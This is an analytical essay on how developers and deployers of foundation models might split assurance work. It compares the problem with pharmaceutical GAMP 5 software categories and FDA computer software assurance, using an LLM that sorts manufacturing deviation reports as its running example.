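# Dividing assurance work between AI model developers and deployers: what pharmaceutical software validation suggests

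## Foundation models, the ways they are adapted, and the assurance question

Assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that a system is fit for a stated use and acceptably safe. Many AI products use a model that one company trained and another deploys, so the two companies have to split that work, and they have no settled rule for doing so.

When drug production departs from an approved procedure or limit, which the industry calls a deviation, someone writes a report. A large manufacturer collects more of these free-text reports than its staff can read for patterns, as Coyne (2026) describes at Eli Lilly in *Applying AI/ML to Deviation Trend Analysis*. Suppose a manufacturer buys access to a language model and uses it to categorize each new report and decide how soon a person must look at it. If the model files a report of residue in a mixing tank under "paperwork error", nobody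 inspects the tank, and the next batch may go out contaminated. The assurance question is who has to show that the model works for this task, and how much of that its developer has already shown.

The case is only slightly ahead of practice. At Merck & Co., Salami, Smith-Goettler and Yadav (2024) proposed combining general-purpose language models with an organisation's historical records of incidents and deviations. At Lilly, software groups deviation reports by meaning, a language model then writes a name and description for each group, and a human expert decides whether the group is a real trend. Rick Jaenisch of the training organisation Open Biopharma, interviewed in PharmTech's *Manufacturing Intelligence Episode 1* (2026), called deviation management the most significant use of generative AI in the industry. That is one trainer's impression and no survey, but it fits the other accounts.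 Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026), in *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making*, go a step further and set out controls under which a model could make some of these decisions without a person approving each one. (GMP, good manufacturing practice, is the body of rules that governs how companies make medicines.)

### What a foundation model is

A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Large language models are the most familiar kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make them. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer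 refines the model with smaller datasets and with rewards for good answers.

No one developing a language model writes a rule for telling a cleaning failure from a clerical slip. A firm that sells ordinary software can identify the function that does a job and the specification behind it, but the developer of a language model has no such function or specification for sorting faults. If the model can sort them, it acquired that ability in training, along with thousands of others, and the only way to find out how well it does so is to try it.

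### Five ways to put one to use

The manufacturer can use the model as supplied. Staff paste a report into a chat window and ask what kind of fault it describes. The manufacturer controls what staff enter and how they use the answer, and the developer controls everything else.

The manufacturer can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user input. It might list its fault categories there, give two examples of each, and ask for the answer "unsure" when a report fits none of them. This does not change the model's weights. Arora's *How Generative AI is Transforming Deviation Management* describes a similar method for Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Investigators answer a fixed set of questions about the event, Copilot follows prewritten prompts to assemble the answers into a report, and qualified staff review it.

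In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the input and adds them to what the model receives. For the sorter, these could be the five most similar past reports, each with the category an investigator eventually gave it. Retrieval makes hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact) less likely, though Bechmann and Albrechtsen warn that it does not eliminate them. They also want the document collection kept under version control and reviewed periodically, so much of the effort goes into maintaining it.

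A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, retrieval or repeated steps. With tools, the sorter could look up the batch in the production database, open an investigation and alert a supervisor. The weights are still the developer's, but a wrong answer now triggers an action before anyone has read it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, which changes the model's weights. The manufacturer would collect old reports with their correct categories and train the model until its answers matched. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. Expert time is the scarce resource, because specialists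 from several disciplines have to agree on the correct answers.

Control over fine-tuning depends on how the developer released the model. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the manufacturer can train on its own machines and keep its data there. When the developer hosts a proprietary model, the developer processes the training data and keeps the weights.

| Form of adaptation | What changes | Who controls the change | Rough effort |
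|---|---|---|---|
| Use as supplied | Nothing | Developer | Almost none |
| System prompt | Instructions | Whoever builds the application | Hours or days of writing and trying out |
| Retrieval | Surrounding software and the text the model reads | Whoever keeps the document collection | A modest software project, then steady upkeep |
| Tools in a scaffold | Surrounding software and what the model can act on | Whoever writes the scaffold | A full software project |
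| Fine-tuning | Weights | Whoever picks the training data, within limits the developer sets on hosted models | Little computing, much expert labelling |

The estimates in the effort column are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, and they exclude testing. Firms also combine these forms of adaptation. For example, a fine-tuned sorter would normally have a system prompt too, and probably retrieval.

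### Developers, deployers and downstream modifiers

The developer is the organisation that trains a foundation model and releases it or sells access to it. The deployer is the organisation that puts a model to use, with or without adapting it. A downstream modifier is a party other than the developer that changes a model, for example by fine-tuning it.

Other sources define these roles differently, which causes confusion. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model for a particular purpose, and "user" for the bank or manufacturer at the end of the chain. The European Union's AI Act calls that last firm the deployer. Williams and colleagues prefer the term "downstream developer", which covers anyone who fine-tunes another company's model or builds a scaffold around it.

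A "downstream modifier", in the European Commission's term, takes on the legal role of the model's provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. If fine-tuning costs under 1% of the original training and computing roughly tracks cost, a typical fine-tuner uses less than a thirtieth of the computing needed to reach that threshold. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning is not meant to trigger a provider's obligations, and a modifier that does cross the threshold has to document only its own changes. A modifier may know too little about the original model even to estimate how much computing its training used. In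 that case, the threshold is a third of 10^25 arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for the rest.

One firm can hold several of these roles. The drug manufacturer is a deployer when it writes a system prompt, and also becomes a downstream modifier when it fine-tunes the model. Anthropic is both developer and deployer of Claude Mythos 5.1, which it runs inside its own product for scanning software for security flaws. The chain can also be longer. A manufacturer that buys finished fault-sorting software may be dealing with a vendor that adapted another company's model, and may never speak to the developer.

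### Evidence about a model and evidence about a system in use

Bengio and colleagues distinguish between a model, such as GPT-5, and a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Evidence about a model comes from testing it on general tasks under conditions the tester chose, while evidence about a system in use shows how the model, instructions, documents, software and staff perform together on one job in one place.

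Developers produce a great deal of evidence about their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to over 200 pages and reports tests in seven areas, including cybersecurity, alignment, safety when the model acts as an agent, and general capabilities. A drug manufacturer can use some of this. Anthropic found the model less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or hallucinate inputs, and both findings are relevant to a model that must sort reports into a fixed list of categories. Anthropic also warns that output quality varies by language, which matters to a plant whose staff write reports in Danish or Korean.

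The card's life-sciences tests cover areas such as protein design and bioinformatics. None of the listed evaluations involves sorting production faults, and Anthropic could hardly have run a useful one, because it does not have the manufacturer's reports or categories and does not know how often the human sorters made mistakes. That error rate is essential because Bechmann and Albrechtsen hold that a new system should miss no more quality problems than the process it replaces, and only the manufacturer can measure the old process. The number of clients also makes it impossible for a developer to test every use. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 client organisations to over 18,000 during 2023.

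Even the developer's own test results depend on more than the model's weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so Anthropic has to state which of the two it examined in each test. When Anthropic tested the model on its own website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, without any change to the weights. One of the manufacturer's reports about bacterial contamination might conceivably trigger a biology safeguard, and finding out would require a trial on real reports.

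Evidence about a system is more relevant, but it transfers poorly to new uses or settings. Lilly's team checked with experts from each production area that the groups its software found matched real trends. That is good evidence for using the software to show patterns to people who then decide, but it would be weak evidence for letting it close reports that no one has read. Bechmann and Albrechtsen likewise ask companies to assess each new process or site, including its language, before assuming that an existing system's intended use covers it.

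The sales contracts make the customer responsible for checking. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make it the customer's responsibility to evaluate whether outputs suit its use case and where a human should review them. OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating accuracy and appropriateness. But a contract can assign this duty without giving the customer the means to carry it out. Under the AI Act, developers must give firms that build on their models documentation of the model's intended tasks, technical specifications and types of training data, with exemptions for some open-source models. Bechmann and Albrechtsen still find detailed information hard to get from proprietary suppliers. More generally, Reed and colleagues say that nobody in the chain has complete information, because developers know their models' failure modes but not the uses, while users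 know the uses but perhaps not the failure modes.

### Why compare with pharmaceutical validation

Pharmaceutical validation means documenting evidence that a system does what its intended use requires. It is a natural comparison because it has long divided work between software suppliers and the drug companies that answer to inspectors for the software they use. The industry's standard guide, GAMP 5, scales that work according to whether a company uses a product as supplied, configures it or has it custom-built. These options look much like the forms of adaptation described above.

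Three views compete on how to divide the work for foundation models:

- Assurance effort should rise with the degree of modification, so that a firm that fine-tunes does more than a firm that writes a prompt.
- Whoever puts a system to use must validate it for that use, however little they changed.
- Duties should follow control and information, so that each party answers for what it can alter and what it is in a position to know.

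The choice among them turns largely on three disputed questions:

- Does the amount of modification predict the change in risk?
- Can a deployer rely on the developer's evidence?
- Does the evidence stay valid when the model changes?

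## How pharmaceutical validation scales effort to the kind of software

Good Automated Manufacturing Practice (GAMP) began as a way for drug companies to control their suppliers. In 1991 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned imports of some products because its inspectors had found computer systems that broke the rules at several European manufacturing sites, according to Wakeham, in *Critical Thinking, Not Categorization*, a white paper from the laboratory-software company Waters. That year specialists from Glaxo, Wellcome and ICI Pharmaceuticals set up a group in Britain to work out what inspectors expected of computers. Wyn (2021) gives the full history in *Happy 30th Anniversary to the GAMP® Community of Practice!*. The group's first document, which members received in March 1994, was a guide for suppliers. It was intended to control the makers of process equipment, writes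 the validation consultant McDowall (2009), in *Understanding and Interpreting the New GAMP 5 Software Categories*.

The GAMP group joined the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) in 2000. GAMP 4, released in December 2001, extended the guidance from manufacturing to all "GxP" work, the family of good-practice rules that also covers laboratories, clinical trials and distribution. "Automated manufacturing" no longer described the scope, so ISPE kept GAMP as a trademark but stopped treating it as an acronym (Stockton, Vuolo-Schuessler and Wakeham, 2025, *Celebrating 25 Years of GAMP® Americas*). GAMP 5 came out in 2008, after the FDA had started to promote risk-based methods. A second edition followed in July 2022, with new appendices that included one on artificial intelligence. The guide is not law, and a company may depart from it if it thinks the matter through and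 documents its reasons.

The software categories for which GAMP is best known are harder to date. Wakeham dates them to GAMP 4, in 2001. McDowall writes that every version has classified software, and that category 1 meant operating systems in versions 1 to 4. His account is more specific, and Wakeham's paper gives it some support, because her definition of a configured product comes from a 1997 text by Guy Wingate, who later led the work on GAMP 4. The 2001 guide certainly had five categories, and some form of them is probably older.

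### Four categories, numbered 1, 3, 4 and 5

GAMP 5 sorts software mainly by how much its users have changed what it does. The drug company, or "regulated user," has to do the sorting.

Category 1 is infrastructure software, such as operating systems, databases, programming languages, office packages, and backup and antivirus tools. In a laboratory, it includes the database engine underneath the program that runs a spectrometer, an instrument for identifying and measuring substances. Companies "qualify" this software, which takes less work than validating it. A spreadsheet package is also category 1, but a template or macro built with it can fall into any of the higher categories. The category also depends on how the software is used. A help-desk tool is category 1 until the company makes it the only place where it records changes to regulated systems, at which point, according to McDowall,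 it needs validation.

Category 3 covers non-configured products, which a laboratory uses as installed, such as the software that runs a simple pH meter. Staff still enter what McDowall calls run-time settings, such as who may log in, which printer to use and what department name goes at the top of a report. These settings adapt the software to where it is used without changing how it collects or analyses data.

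Category 4 covers configured products, where the laboratory uses the vendor's own tools to fit the software to its way of working. The usual example is a laboratory information management system (LIMS), which tracks samples and results. One laboratory may set it to report results to two decimal places and another to three.

Category 5 is custom software written for one company's needs. Even small programs count, such as a macro that a chemist writes to process a batch of spectra in one click, or a Visual Basic script inside a spreadsheet.

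Each category has its own documents and tests, which *Understanding and Interpreting the GAMP 5 Life Cycle Models for Software* (McDowall, 2010) shows in a series of V-shaped diagrams. Specifications run down the left arm of the V, from what users need to how each piece of code will work. The bottom of the V represents building the system. Tests run up the right arm, each checking the system against the specification at the same height.

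| Category | What the company specifies | What the company tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Infrastructure | Name, version, supplier, location and settings | Correct installation, and a simple demonstration that it works |
| 3 Non-configured product | User requirements | The functions it will use, in one round, against the user requirements |
| 4 Configured product | User requirements, a functional specification (often the vendor's) and every configured setting | The settings, then the whole system against the functional specification and the user requirements |
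| 5 Custom application | User requirements, functions, design and individual code modules | Each module, the modules together, the whole system, and then acceptance by users |

The user requirements describe what the system must do, and the functional specification describes how it will do it. Actual practice is less strict than the table. In his audits of commercial software companies, McDowall never found more than three of the four levels of specification for custom code. He also offers a shorter process for category 4 software, in which the laboratory checks its settings against the list and does all its testing in one round at the end.

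The work increases down the table's columns, but the table also records who wrote the code. A laboratory that buys a category 3 product writes no design specification and tests no modules because the vendor has already done both. McDowall describes a single V, of which the vendor does one part and the user the rest. The full set of specifications and tests exists, or should exist, for every category. The drug company's share of the V grows from category 3 to category 5, and the company does all of it when it writes custom code in-house.

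GAMP 5 dropped category 2, which had covered firmware, the software a manufacturer builds into an instrument on a chip. Firmware had come to range from a few fixed instructions to programs that users write themselves, so GAMP 5 allowed each case to go into whichever remaining category suited it. McDowall thought this was a mistake for laboratories. Chapter 1058 of the United States Pharmacopeia called for them to qualify simple instruments such as balances, while GAMP 5 now seemed to call for validating the same instruments. He advised keeping category 2 for instruments whose functions the user cannot change. For a programmable instrument, such as a dispenser that stores a laboratory's own dilution routines, he would qualify the basic instrument first and then specify and test each routine as category 5.

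Five years later he was one of five co-authors who tried to reconcile the two documents. Vuolo-Schuessler, Newton and colleagues (2014), in *Harmonizing USP &lt;1058&gt; and GAMP for Analytical Instrument Qualification*, distinguish firmware that only controls the instrument, firmware that also calculates, and firmware that users can program. A laboratory that qualifies the instrument over its working range also tests the first kind. Both sides of the dispute had ended up sorting firmware by what a user could make it do, giving little weight to the fact that it sat on a chip.

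### Configuration, customisation and the scripting rule

The distinction between categories 4 and 5 affects cost the most, because a company whose software falls in category 5 must specify, test, version and back up source code. The distinction depends on the words "configuration" and "customisation", which neither the FDA's glossary nor GAMP 5's defined in 2009, so McDowall supplied his own definitions. Configuration means changing a product's function with tools that the supplier provides, for example by filling in the text of a drop-down menu, switching a function on or off, dragging elements around a screen, or building a report from standard parts. Customisation means writing software, whether in a general programming language, in macro instructions or in a scripting language that works only inside the product.

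Many products come with a scripting language. Under GAMP 5, components written in that language to meet a particular business need count as category 5, or custom software. Marketing departments often call this work "configuration" because customers fear custom code. But a script written for a laboratory's LIMS is the laboratory's custom code, even if the vendor supplied the language, the manual and the training.

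The rule is clear when someone types a script but less clear in other cases. Some vendors offer modular configuration tools that generate large blocks of code from a few choices on a screen, and McDowall concedes that these make the rule open to argument again. His definitions depend on what the user does, which can change with the software's design.

A product's category also depends on how a laboratory uses it. McDowall validated the same application on two instruments. On a time-of-flight mass spectrometer, the laboratory ran it as installed, so it was category 3. On a triple-quadrupole instrument for measuring drugs in biological samples, the laboratory had configured electronic signatures, so it was category 4. The vendor had shipped the same program both times, so no single category label from the vendor could have been right for both uses.

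The classification therefore depends on honesty from the people who will have to do the validation. McDowall noticed that many spectroscopists argued for category 3 because it meant less validation. He warns that a laboratory that classes a category 4 system as category 3 will later pay more to fill the gap in validation than it saved, but this is true only if someone finds the gap.

### The risk method, and what category contributes to it

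A category describes how much of a system someone has changed, but not what happens if the system fails. GAMP 5 has a separate method for that, which a company applies to each function or requirement. The company first rates the severity of harm if the function fails and the probability that it will fail, and combines the two to get a risk class, with class 1 the most serious. It then combines the class with detectability, meaning how reliably someone or something would notice the failure, to get a priority of high, medium or low.

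Wakeham gives the example of a requirement that only authorised users can get into a system holding quality-control data. (Waters sells such systems and the service of validating them.) Most companies would rate the severity of a failure as high, since it would let an outsider reach regulated test results. If the product's standard log-in meets the requirement, the company may rate the probability of failure as low, which gives class 2. If the company had to configure or write the access control, it may rate the probability higher, which gives class 1.

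The next factor is detectability, and here Wakeham leaves the outcome open. The priority falls if a supervisor reads the access log every morning and would spot a stranger's name, and it rises if nobody reads the log. A standard log-in that nobody watches might therefore deserve as much testing as a custom one whose log someone reviews daily.

Software category therefore mainly affects the probability rating. Severity depends on the business process, so a wrong purity result is as dangerous from an off-the-shelf program as from a custom one. Category affects detectability only where the company relies on the system's own alarms or exception reports to catch the fault, rather than on a person downstream.

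Even the link between software category and probability of failure is a premise, as Wakeham says, and neither she nor McDowall gives failure rates by category. The reasoning behind it is sensible enough. Other customers have run a standard product and found many of its faults, whereas custom software has no history of use or reliability record, as Vuolo-Schuessler and colleagues point out. McDowall adds that users who can change more can break more, which he calls the "screwup factor". Both arguments are about conventional software, in which a function that nobody has changed keeps doing what it did for the last customer.

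The priority determines where testing effort goes. In the Waters procedure, consultants plan test cases for high- and medium-priority requirements. The priority does not determine which tests to write, as Wakeham illustrates with the requirement that a laboratory user must not be able to delete data. A moderately competent tester checks that a user without deletion rights cannot delete data, and that the system records a deletion by someone who has those rights. A better tester also asks whether a user can log in under a role they do not hold, whether someone could grant deletion rights improperly, whether anyone can switch off or edit the audit trail, and whether a reviewer can filter the trail to find deletions. Testing the software alone would not settle whether someone could grant rights improperly, because that depends partly on office procedure.

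### Supplier assessment and the reuse of vendor tests

If the vendor has done part of the V, the drug company needs evidence that the vendor did it properly, which it gets through a supplier assessment. The company can send auditors to the vendor's offices. It can also read the vendor's certificates and its procedures for writing, testing and securing software, and ask how the product protects records and tracks changes to them. The depth of the assessment should depend on what the software will do.

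If the assessment goes well, the company can skip work that the vendor has already done, as in McDowall's short form for category 4. Under GAMP 5, the user need not own the functional specification, so the laboratory does not write one if it confirms during an audit that the vendor's is sound. The laboratory still writes and numbers its user requirements. A table called a traceability matrix links each requirement to the setting that implements it and the test that checks it, so a gap shows up as an empty cell.

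Vendors can also supply tests for the customer to run. Waters provides a standard protocol for commonly used functions, and its consultants then draft a second set of tests around the customer's risks, which the customer's staff carry out. The contents pages of the second edition of GAMP 5 list "Leveraging Supplier Input" in the chapter on efficiency improvements (ISPE, 2022). Reusing a vendor's work saves the customer from repeating it, but the customer keeps full responsibility.

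The second edition also gives more weight to audits and contracts, largely because so much software now runs on someone else's servers. Agazzi and Menin note in *ISPE GAMP 5 Guidance Second Edition*, an article in the magazine of the automation-software vendor COPA-DATA, that GxP rules do not apply directly to cloud providers. A drug company may have to judge these providers by general standards for running IT services and write any further requirements into the contract. Regulators are moving the same way, and a draft revision of PIC/S's *Annex 11*, the European rules on computerised systems, has a section on managing suppliers.

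Reusing a vendor's validation typically goes wrong when the laboratory relies on it too much. The version of Chapter 1058 that Vuolo-Schuessler and colleagues set out to revise assumed that the vendor had done all the validation and that the laboratory only had to draw on it. That may be nearly true for an instrument with fixed firmware. But if a networked system has the laboratory's own settings and macros, relying on the vendor leaves them untested, because the vendor tested only the standard functions. Wakeham calls a vendor's claim to sell a "prevalidated" system meaningless. Her remark carries some weight because she works for a vendor, although a vendor that also sells validation consulting has little to lose by making it.

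### Categories as checklists

People in the field disagree about how much a system's software category should determine its validation. McDowall (2010) treats the life cycle attached to a category as the main way to determine how much validation a system needs. Wakeham calls it illogical to base the validation approach on category at all, because category alone cannot determine risk priority.

She objects to how companies used the scheme. They turned GAMP 5's examples of suitable activities into a checklist for each category, though the examples were never meant for this, then gave every new system a category number and completed the matching list. This produced a great deal of documentation, whether or not the system was fit for its job. By her account, GAMP 5 kept the categories in 2008 partly for convenience, because so many companies had already written them into their policies.

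A single category also fits few real systems. A modern pH meter is a category 3 device, but it may let the user choose its serial output, which adds a small category 4 element. Waters' chromatography software, Empower, has standard parts, configured parts such as report templates, and custom calculations. A laboratory that never uses the custom calculations may have no category 5 elements to validate.

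GAMP's original laboratory guide tried finer categories, crossing seven classes of instrument with five classes of business impact. A critic in Chromatography Online found the 35-cell grid too complicated to manage. Some systems also fitted more than one class, so a company could understate a system's impact. The second edition replaced the subcategories and their prescribed activities with a continuum of activities that depends on risk.

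The main guide moved in the same direction in 2022. Agazzi and Menin report that the second edition treats the categories as a continuum and applies them to components rather than, as before, to products. Category is now one input to the testing effort, alongside risk analysis, vendor evaluation, how new and complex the system is, and "critical thinking", which has its own appendix. McDowall had always said that the categories have no sharp boundaries, and had drawn a combined life cycle for configured products with custom additions, so the two camps disagree less than their slogans imply.

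Wakeham is right that software in the same category can end up with different priorities, as her access-control example shows. But a company can also use the categories to determine which specifications and tests it needs, and whether the vendor must have produced them. Her argument does not address this use, and a risk score does not provide that information. An inspector can also see whether a company followed a checklist, an advantage that critics of checklists seldom mention. Critical thinking is harder to inspect, and it requires skilled practitioners, whom Waters and others hire out.

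### The FDA's computer software assurance guidance

The FDA has since published a method that does not use categories. Its *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) applies to software that medical-device makers use to produce devices or run their quality systems. It does not cover software inside devices, and it is not addressed to drug manufacturers, although the FDA consulted its drug centre on it. Its recommendations are not binding. It says companies can apply the approach to artificial intelligence and machine learning tools, and refers readers to the second edition of GAMP 5 for further methods.

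The FDA issued its final software assurance guidance on 24 September 2025 and replaced it on 3 February 2026 with the version now in force, so sources give both dates. Medmarc's *FDA's Software Assurance Guidance Emphasizes Risk Management* explains that the second version aligned the wording with a new quality regulation for devices, which had taken effect the day before. Stockton and colleagues point out that ISPE had put the same ideas into a GAMP guide in 2020, two years before the FDA's first draft.

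A company following the guidance starts from the intended use of each feature, function or operation and asks whether a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. If so, the feature poses a "high process risk", and the company matches its effort to the possible harm to a patient. Other features need less effort. For high-risk features, the company may want scripted tests, in which a tester follows written steps and compares the results with expected ones. For the rest, it can often rely on unscripted testing, in which an experienced tester tries to break the software and notes what happens. The record should state the intended use, the risk analysis, what the company tested, what went wrong, and who did the testing and when.

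The FDA asks companies to consider failures that are reasonably foreseeable, "as opposed to likely". A power cut may be improbable in any given month, but a company can foresee one over the life of a system and so must plan for it. In GAMP's method, a system's software category affects its risk rating mainly through the probability of failure. The FDA's first sorting of features leaves out probability, which removes most of the category's influence. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that some who commented on the draft wanted its terms to stay closer to the international guideline on quality risk management, which defines risk by combining probability with severity.

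Two of the FDA's examples show that risk depends on whether a person or the software checks the materials. In both, a planning system orders materials and delivers them to the production line. In the first factory, a qualified person checks the materials before use, so a mix-up should end with a rejected delivery, and the risk is not high. In the second, the software also does that check, and no qualified person looks at the materials first, so the risk is high. The difference in risk would be the same if both factories had bought the software off the shelf.

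Modifying software can still increase the validation it needs. A company that uses a commercial spreadsheet to record times and temperatures from a curing process may only need to assess the vendor and install the software correctly. If it adds a formula that calculates statistics from those readings to monitor the process, it may have to validate the formula. The company has then both changed the software and given it a more important task, and the example does not show how much each contributes to the need for validation.

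Companies can rely on evidence from software vendors under this scheme. If a company cannot audit a vendor, the FDA lets it use other information, such as certificates and development documents. For some lower-risk features, the vendor's work may be all the assurance the company needs. One example is a reporting tool that draws graphs. The vendor has validated the tool and nobody uses it to make quality decisions, so the company does no further testing after assessing the vendor and checking the installation.

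The guidance also gives the example of a system for managing nonconformances, the device industry's equivalent of deviations in drug manufacturing. The device maker has bought a commercial product, configured it and assessed the vendor. Opening a new record is not high-risk, because staff separate and label the affected product by other means, so some exploratory testing is enough. The electronic signature is not high-risk either, and users test it in realistic scenarios. A third function prompts staff to decide whether the company needs to correct or recall faulty product that has already left the factory. If that prompt fails to appear, a necessary recall may never start, so the company writes a detailed test protocol, repeats the tests under varied conditions and has an authorised person sign the results. The testing differs even though all three functions belong to the same configured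 product, which GAMP would put in category 4.

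## View one: assurance effort should rise with the degree of modification

Drug companies already have written procedures for GAMP's tiers, so the simplest proposal is to extend those procedures to language models. A drug company that uses a model as supplied would do the least assurance work. One that adds instructions or documents would do more, and one that retrains the model or builds software around it would do the most.

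### Why the tiers might carry over

The best argument for this view is that it avoids duplicated work. If each of the 18,000 organisations using Microsoft's OpenAI service at the end of 2023 checked whether the model reads Danish and keeps to a list of permitted answers, they would run much the same tests 18,000 times. Most would also run them less well than OpenAI, which has the weights, the training records and the specialists. In GAMP's terms, the developer has done its part of the V-model, and the customer should assess that work and reuse it. According to Bioprocess Guide, an online reference for the industry, the verification standard ASTM E2500 follows the same principle of using the best available knowledge, including the supplier's, instead of testing every component in the same way.

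Assurance effort should also go into checking what nobody has checked before. An unmodified model has many users who can find its faults, but a fine-tuned model may have only one. Suppose the manufacturer trains its sorter on old reports from a plant's night supervisor, who filed nearly everything under "paperwork error". The sorter may learn the supervisor's habit, and none of the developer's other customers will come across the fault.

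Small firms are also limited in what they can check. A contract manufacturer with 60 staff can collect 300 past reports and count how many the model sorts correctly, but it cannot inspect training data it has never seen. If the firm has not modified the model, asking for much more than that count would mostly produce paperwork. The consultancy TechnoLynx similarly warns in *GAMP Software Categories* that treating everything as category 5 wastes resources.

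Modification is also easy to check, which may be the most persuasive argument to a quality department. An inspector can tell from records whether a company changed a model's weights or wrote code around it, but whether the company judged its risks sensibly is debatable. The degree of modification is a cruder measure than risk, but it has the advantage that both sides can verify it. Tying assurance effort to modification also gives a company a reason not to fine-tune a model when a prompt would do the job.

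The deployer has to do some testing even under category 3, so it must still check that a sorter used as supplied works on real deviation reports. The tier determines how much additional work is needed.

### Which adaptation goes in which category

Applied to the deviation sorter, the tiers would look like this. Each row adds to the requirements of category 3.

| What the manufacturer does | Category | What it specifies | What it tests |
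|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the model as supplied | 3 | The fault categories and the error rate it can accept | Sorting of real reports, in one round |
| Adds a system prompt or retrieval | 4 | Also every instruction, example, document source and search setting | Also whether the software finds the right documents, then the whole system |
| Fine-tunes the model | 5 | Also the training data, labelling rules and training settings | Also the quality of the labels, and the tuned model against the original |
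| Builds a custom scaffold | 5 | Also the design and the code modules | Also each module, then the modules together |

GAMP now classifies components, so one sorter can have several categories. A fine-tuned model with a system prompt would have category 5 weights and a category 4 prompt, and would run on category 1 servers.

Practitioner sources support only parts of this table. TechnoLynx treats an unmodified pre-trained model as a possible category 3 component and says that fine-tuning on company data moves it to category 5. Its *GAMP Software Categories Explained* divides a single system the same way, with the programming framework in category 1, the pre-trained architecture in 3 or 4, and weights the company trained itself in 5. The placement of custom scaffolds follows directly from GAMP's rule on custom code. The row for prompts and retrieval is an extrapolation from McDowall's 2009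 definition of configuration, which he wrote for laboratory software before this technology existed. The last two columns are similarly extrapolated from his test plans, and no regulator has endorsed these columns.

### ISPE's AI guide and the consultants

ISPE published the *ISPE GAMP Guide: Artificial Intelligence* in July 2025. According to ISPE (2025), the guide's approach suits "standard and configurable products as well as custom applications". These are GAMP categories 3, 4 and 5, although ISPE's description doesn't use the numbers. The guide also defines what the industry should expect of suppliers, both outside vendors and a company's own developers.

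However, ISPE's summaries do not recommend basing effort on those product types. In *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems* (2025), the guide's leaders, Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, say that the guide scales the work by risk and critical thinking. They list model testing and whole-system testing as separate concerns, and they add duties that were not in the old categories, such as governing training data and monitoring on live data. Neither summary assigns a category to a prompt, a document collection or a fine-tuned model.

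The guide covers language models. In *New ISPE Framework Targets Uncertainty In Pharma's AI Deployment*, Stockton and Heitmann told Bioprocess Online that one of the guide's case studies uses them to summarise safety information about medicines. They described the approach there as risk-based too. So ISPE has kept the vocabulary of view one but shifted the emphasis to risk, much as it did in the 2022 edition of GAMP 5.

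Unclear responsibilities were one reason for writing the guide. Stockton and colleagues say that AI projects failed or stalled at the pilot stage partly because companies lacked a common language with suppliers and it was unclear who did what. They cite an estimate that 80% of AI projects fail. A simple table of tiers would at least give both sides a common reference for who does what.

Consultants disagree about which GAMP 5 category AI belongs in. The trade site Automation Inside, in *GAMP 5 and AI*, puts all AI-based systems in category 5, which it calls "Configurable or Custom Applications". That name is wrong, since configured products are category 4, and the rule would leave view one with only one tier of assurance effort. TechnoLynx argues in *How to Classify and Validate AI/ML Software Under GAMP 5* (2026) against forcing AI software into one legacy category. It has seen companies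 try this and fail in two ways, about equally often. Some tested for fixed input-output behaviour that the model was never built to show. Others took on so much revalidation that every model update required months of work. These are one firm's impressions of its own clients, and it sells classification as a service, but both failures sound plausible.

TechnoLynx would start with a specific statement of intended use, then assess the impact on product quality, patients and data. A model that flags images for a human inspector would get moderate assurance effort, and one that releases batches on its own would get full effort. Both could be the same model with the same modifications, so this approach directly contradicts view one, although TechnoLynx elsewhere uses the categories to sort components.

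### Is a system prompt configuration or a script?

The category assigned to prompts matters most, because nearly every deployer writes one. The choice depends on McDowall's distinction between configuring a product with the supplier's tools (category 4) and writing software, including scripts (category 5).

A system prompt looks like configuration. The deployer types ordinary language into a field the developer supplies, and the model's weights don't change. The deployer can print the prompt and put it under version control like any other setting. Advice from the consulting firm EY fits this reading. EY says that when a model drafts deviation reports, the company must define the prompt structure, limit the data sources the model can reach, and log and version the model's output.

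But a prompt can also do the same job as a script. "Put any report that mentions residue in the cleaning category, unless the equipment was already quarantined" is a conditional instruction that the manufacturer wrote for its own business need. If the same rule were written in a LIMS's scripting language, it would count as custom code under GAMP 5. A model developer also cannot test prompts its customers have not yet written, whereas a LIMS vendor can test both positions of a switch, and most entries in a menu, before shipping the product. McDowall had no reason to consider this difference. If category 4 gets lighter treatment because the vendor has already tried the available settings, the case for treating prompts the same way is weak.

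Moving prompts to category 5 does not solve the problem, because the extra work there is designed for code. A programmer can test one module of a program separately, but a model reads each sentence of a prompt together with everything else, so a new instruction about residue may change how it handles reports about labels. The sensible treatment combines elements of both categories by recording the prompt as a configured setting and rerunning the whole set of test reports whenever anyone edits it. A company could still call the prompt category 4, but it would be doing more testing than that category normally implies.

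Retrieval raises a milder version of the same difficulty. The number of past reports the software fetches is a setting. The reports would count as data in an ordinary system, and adding a record to a LIMS does not change the software's category. But adding five badly categorised reports to the sorter's collection could change how it files the next one. The mapping therefore has to treat the collection as part of the configuration, which GAMP's categories did not require for a laboratory's stored results.

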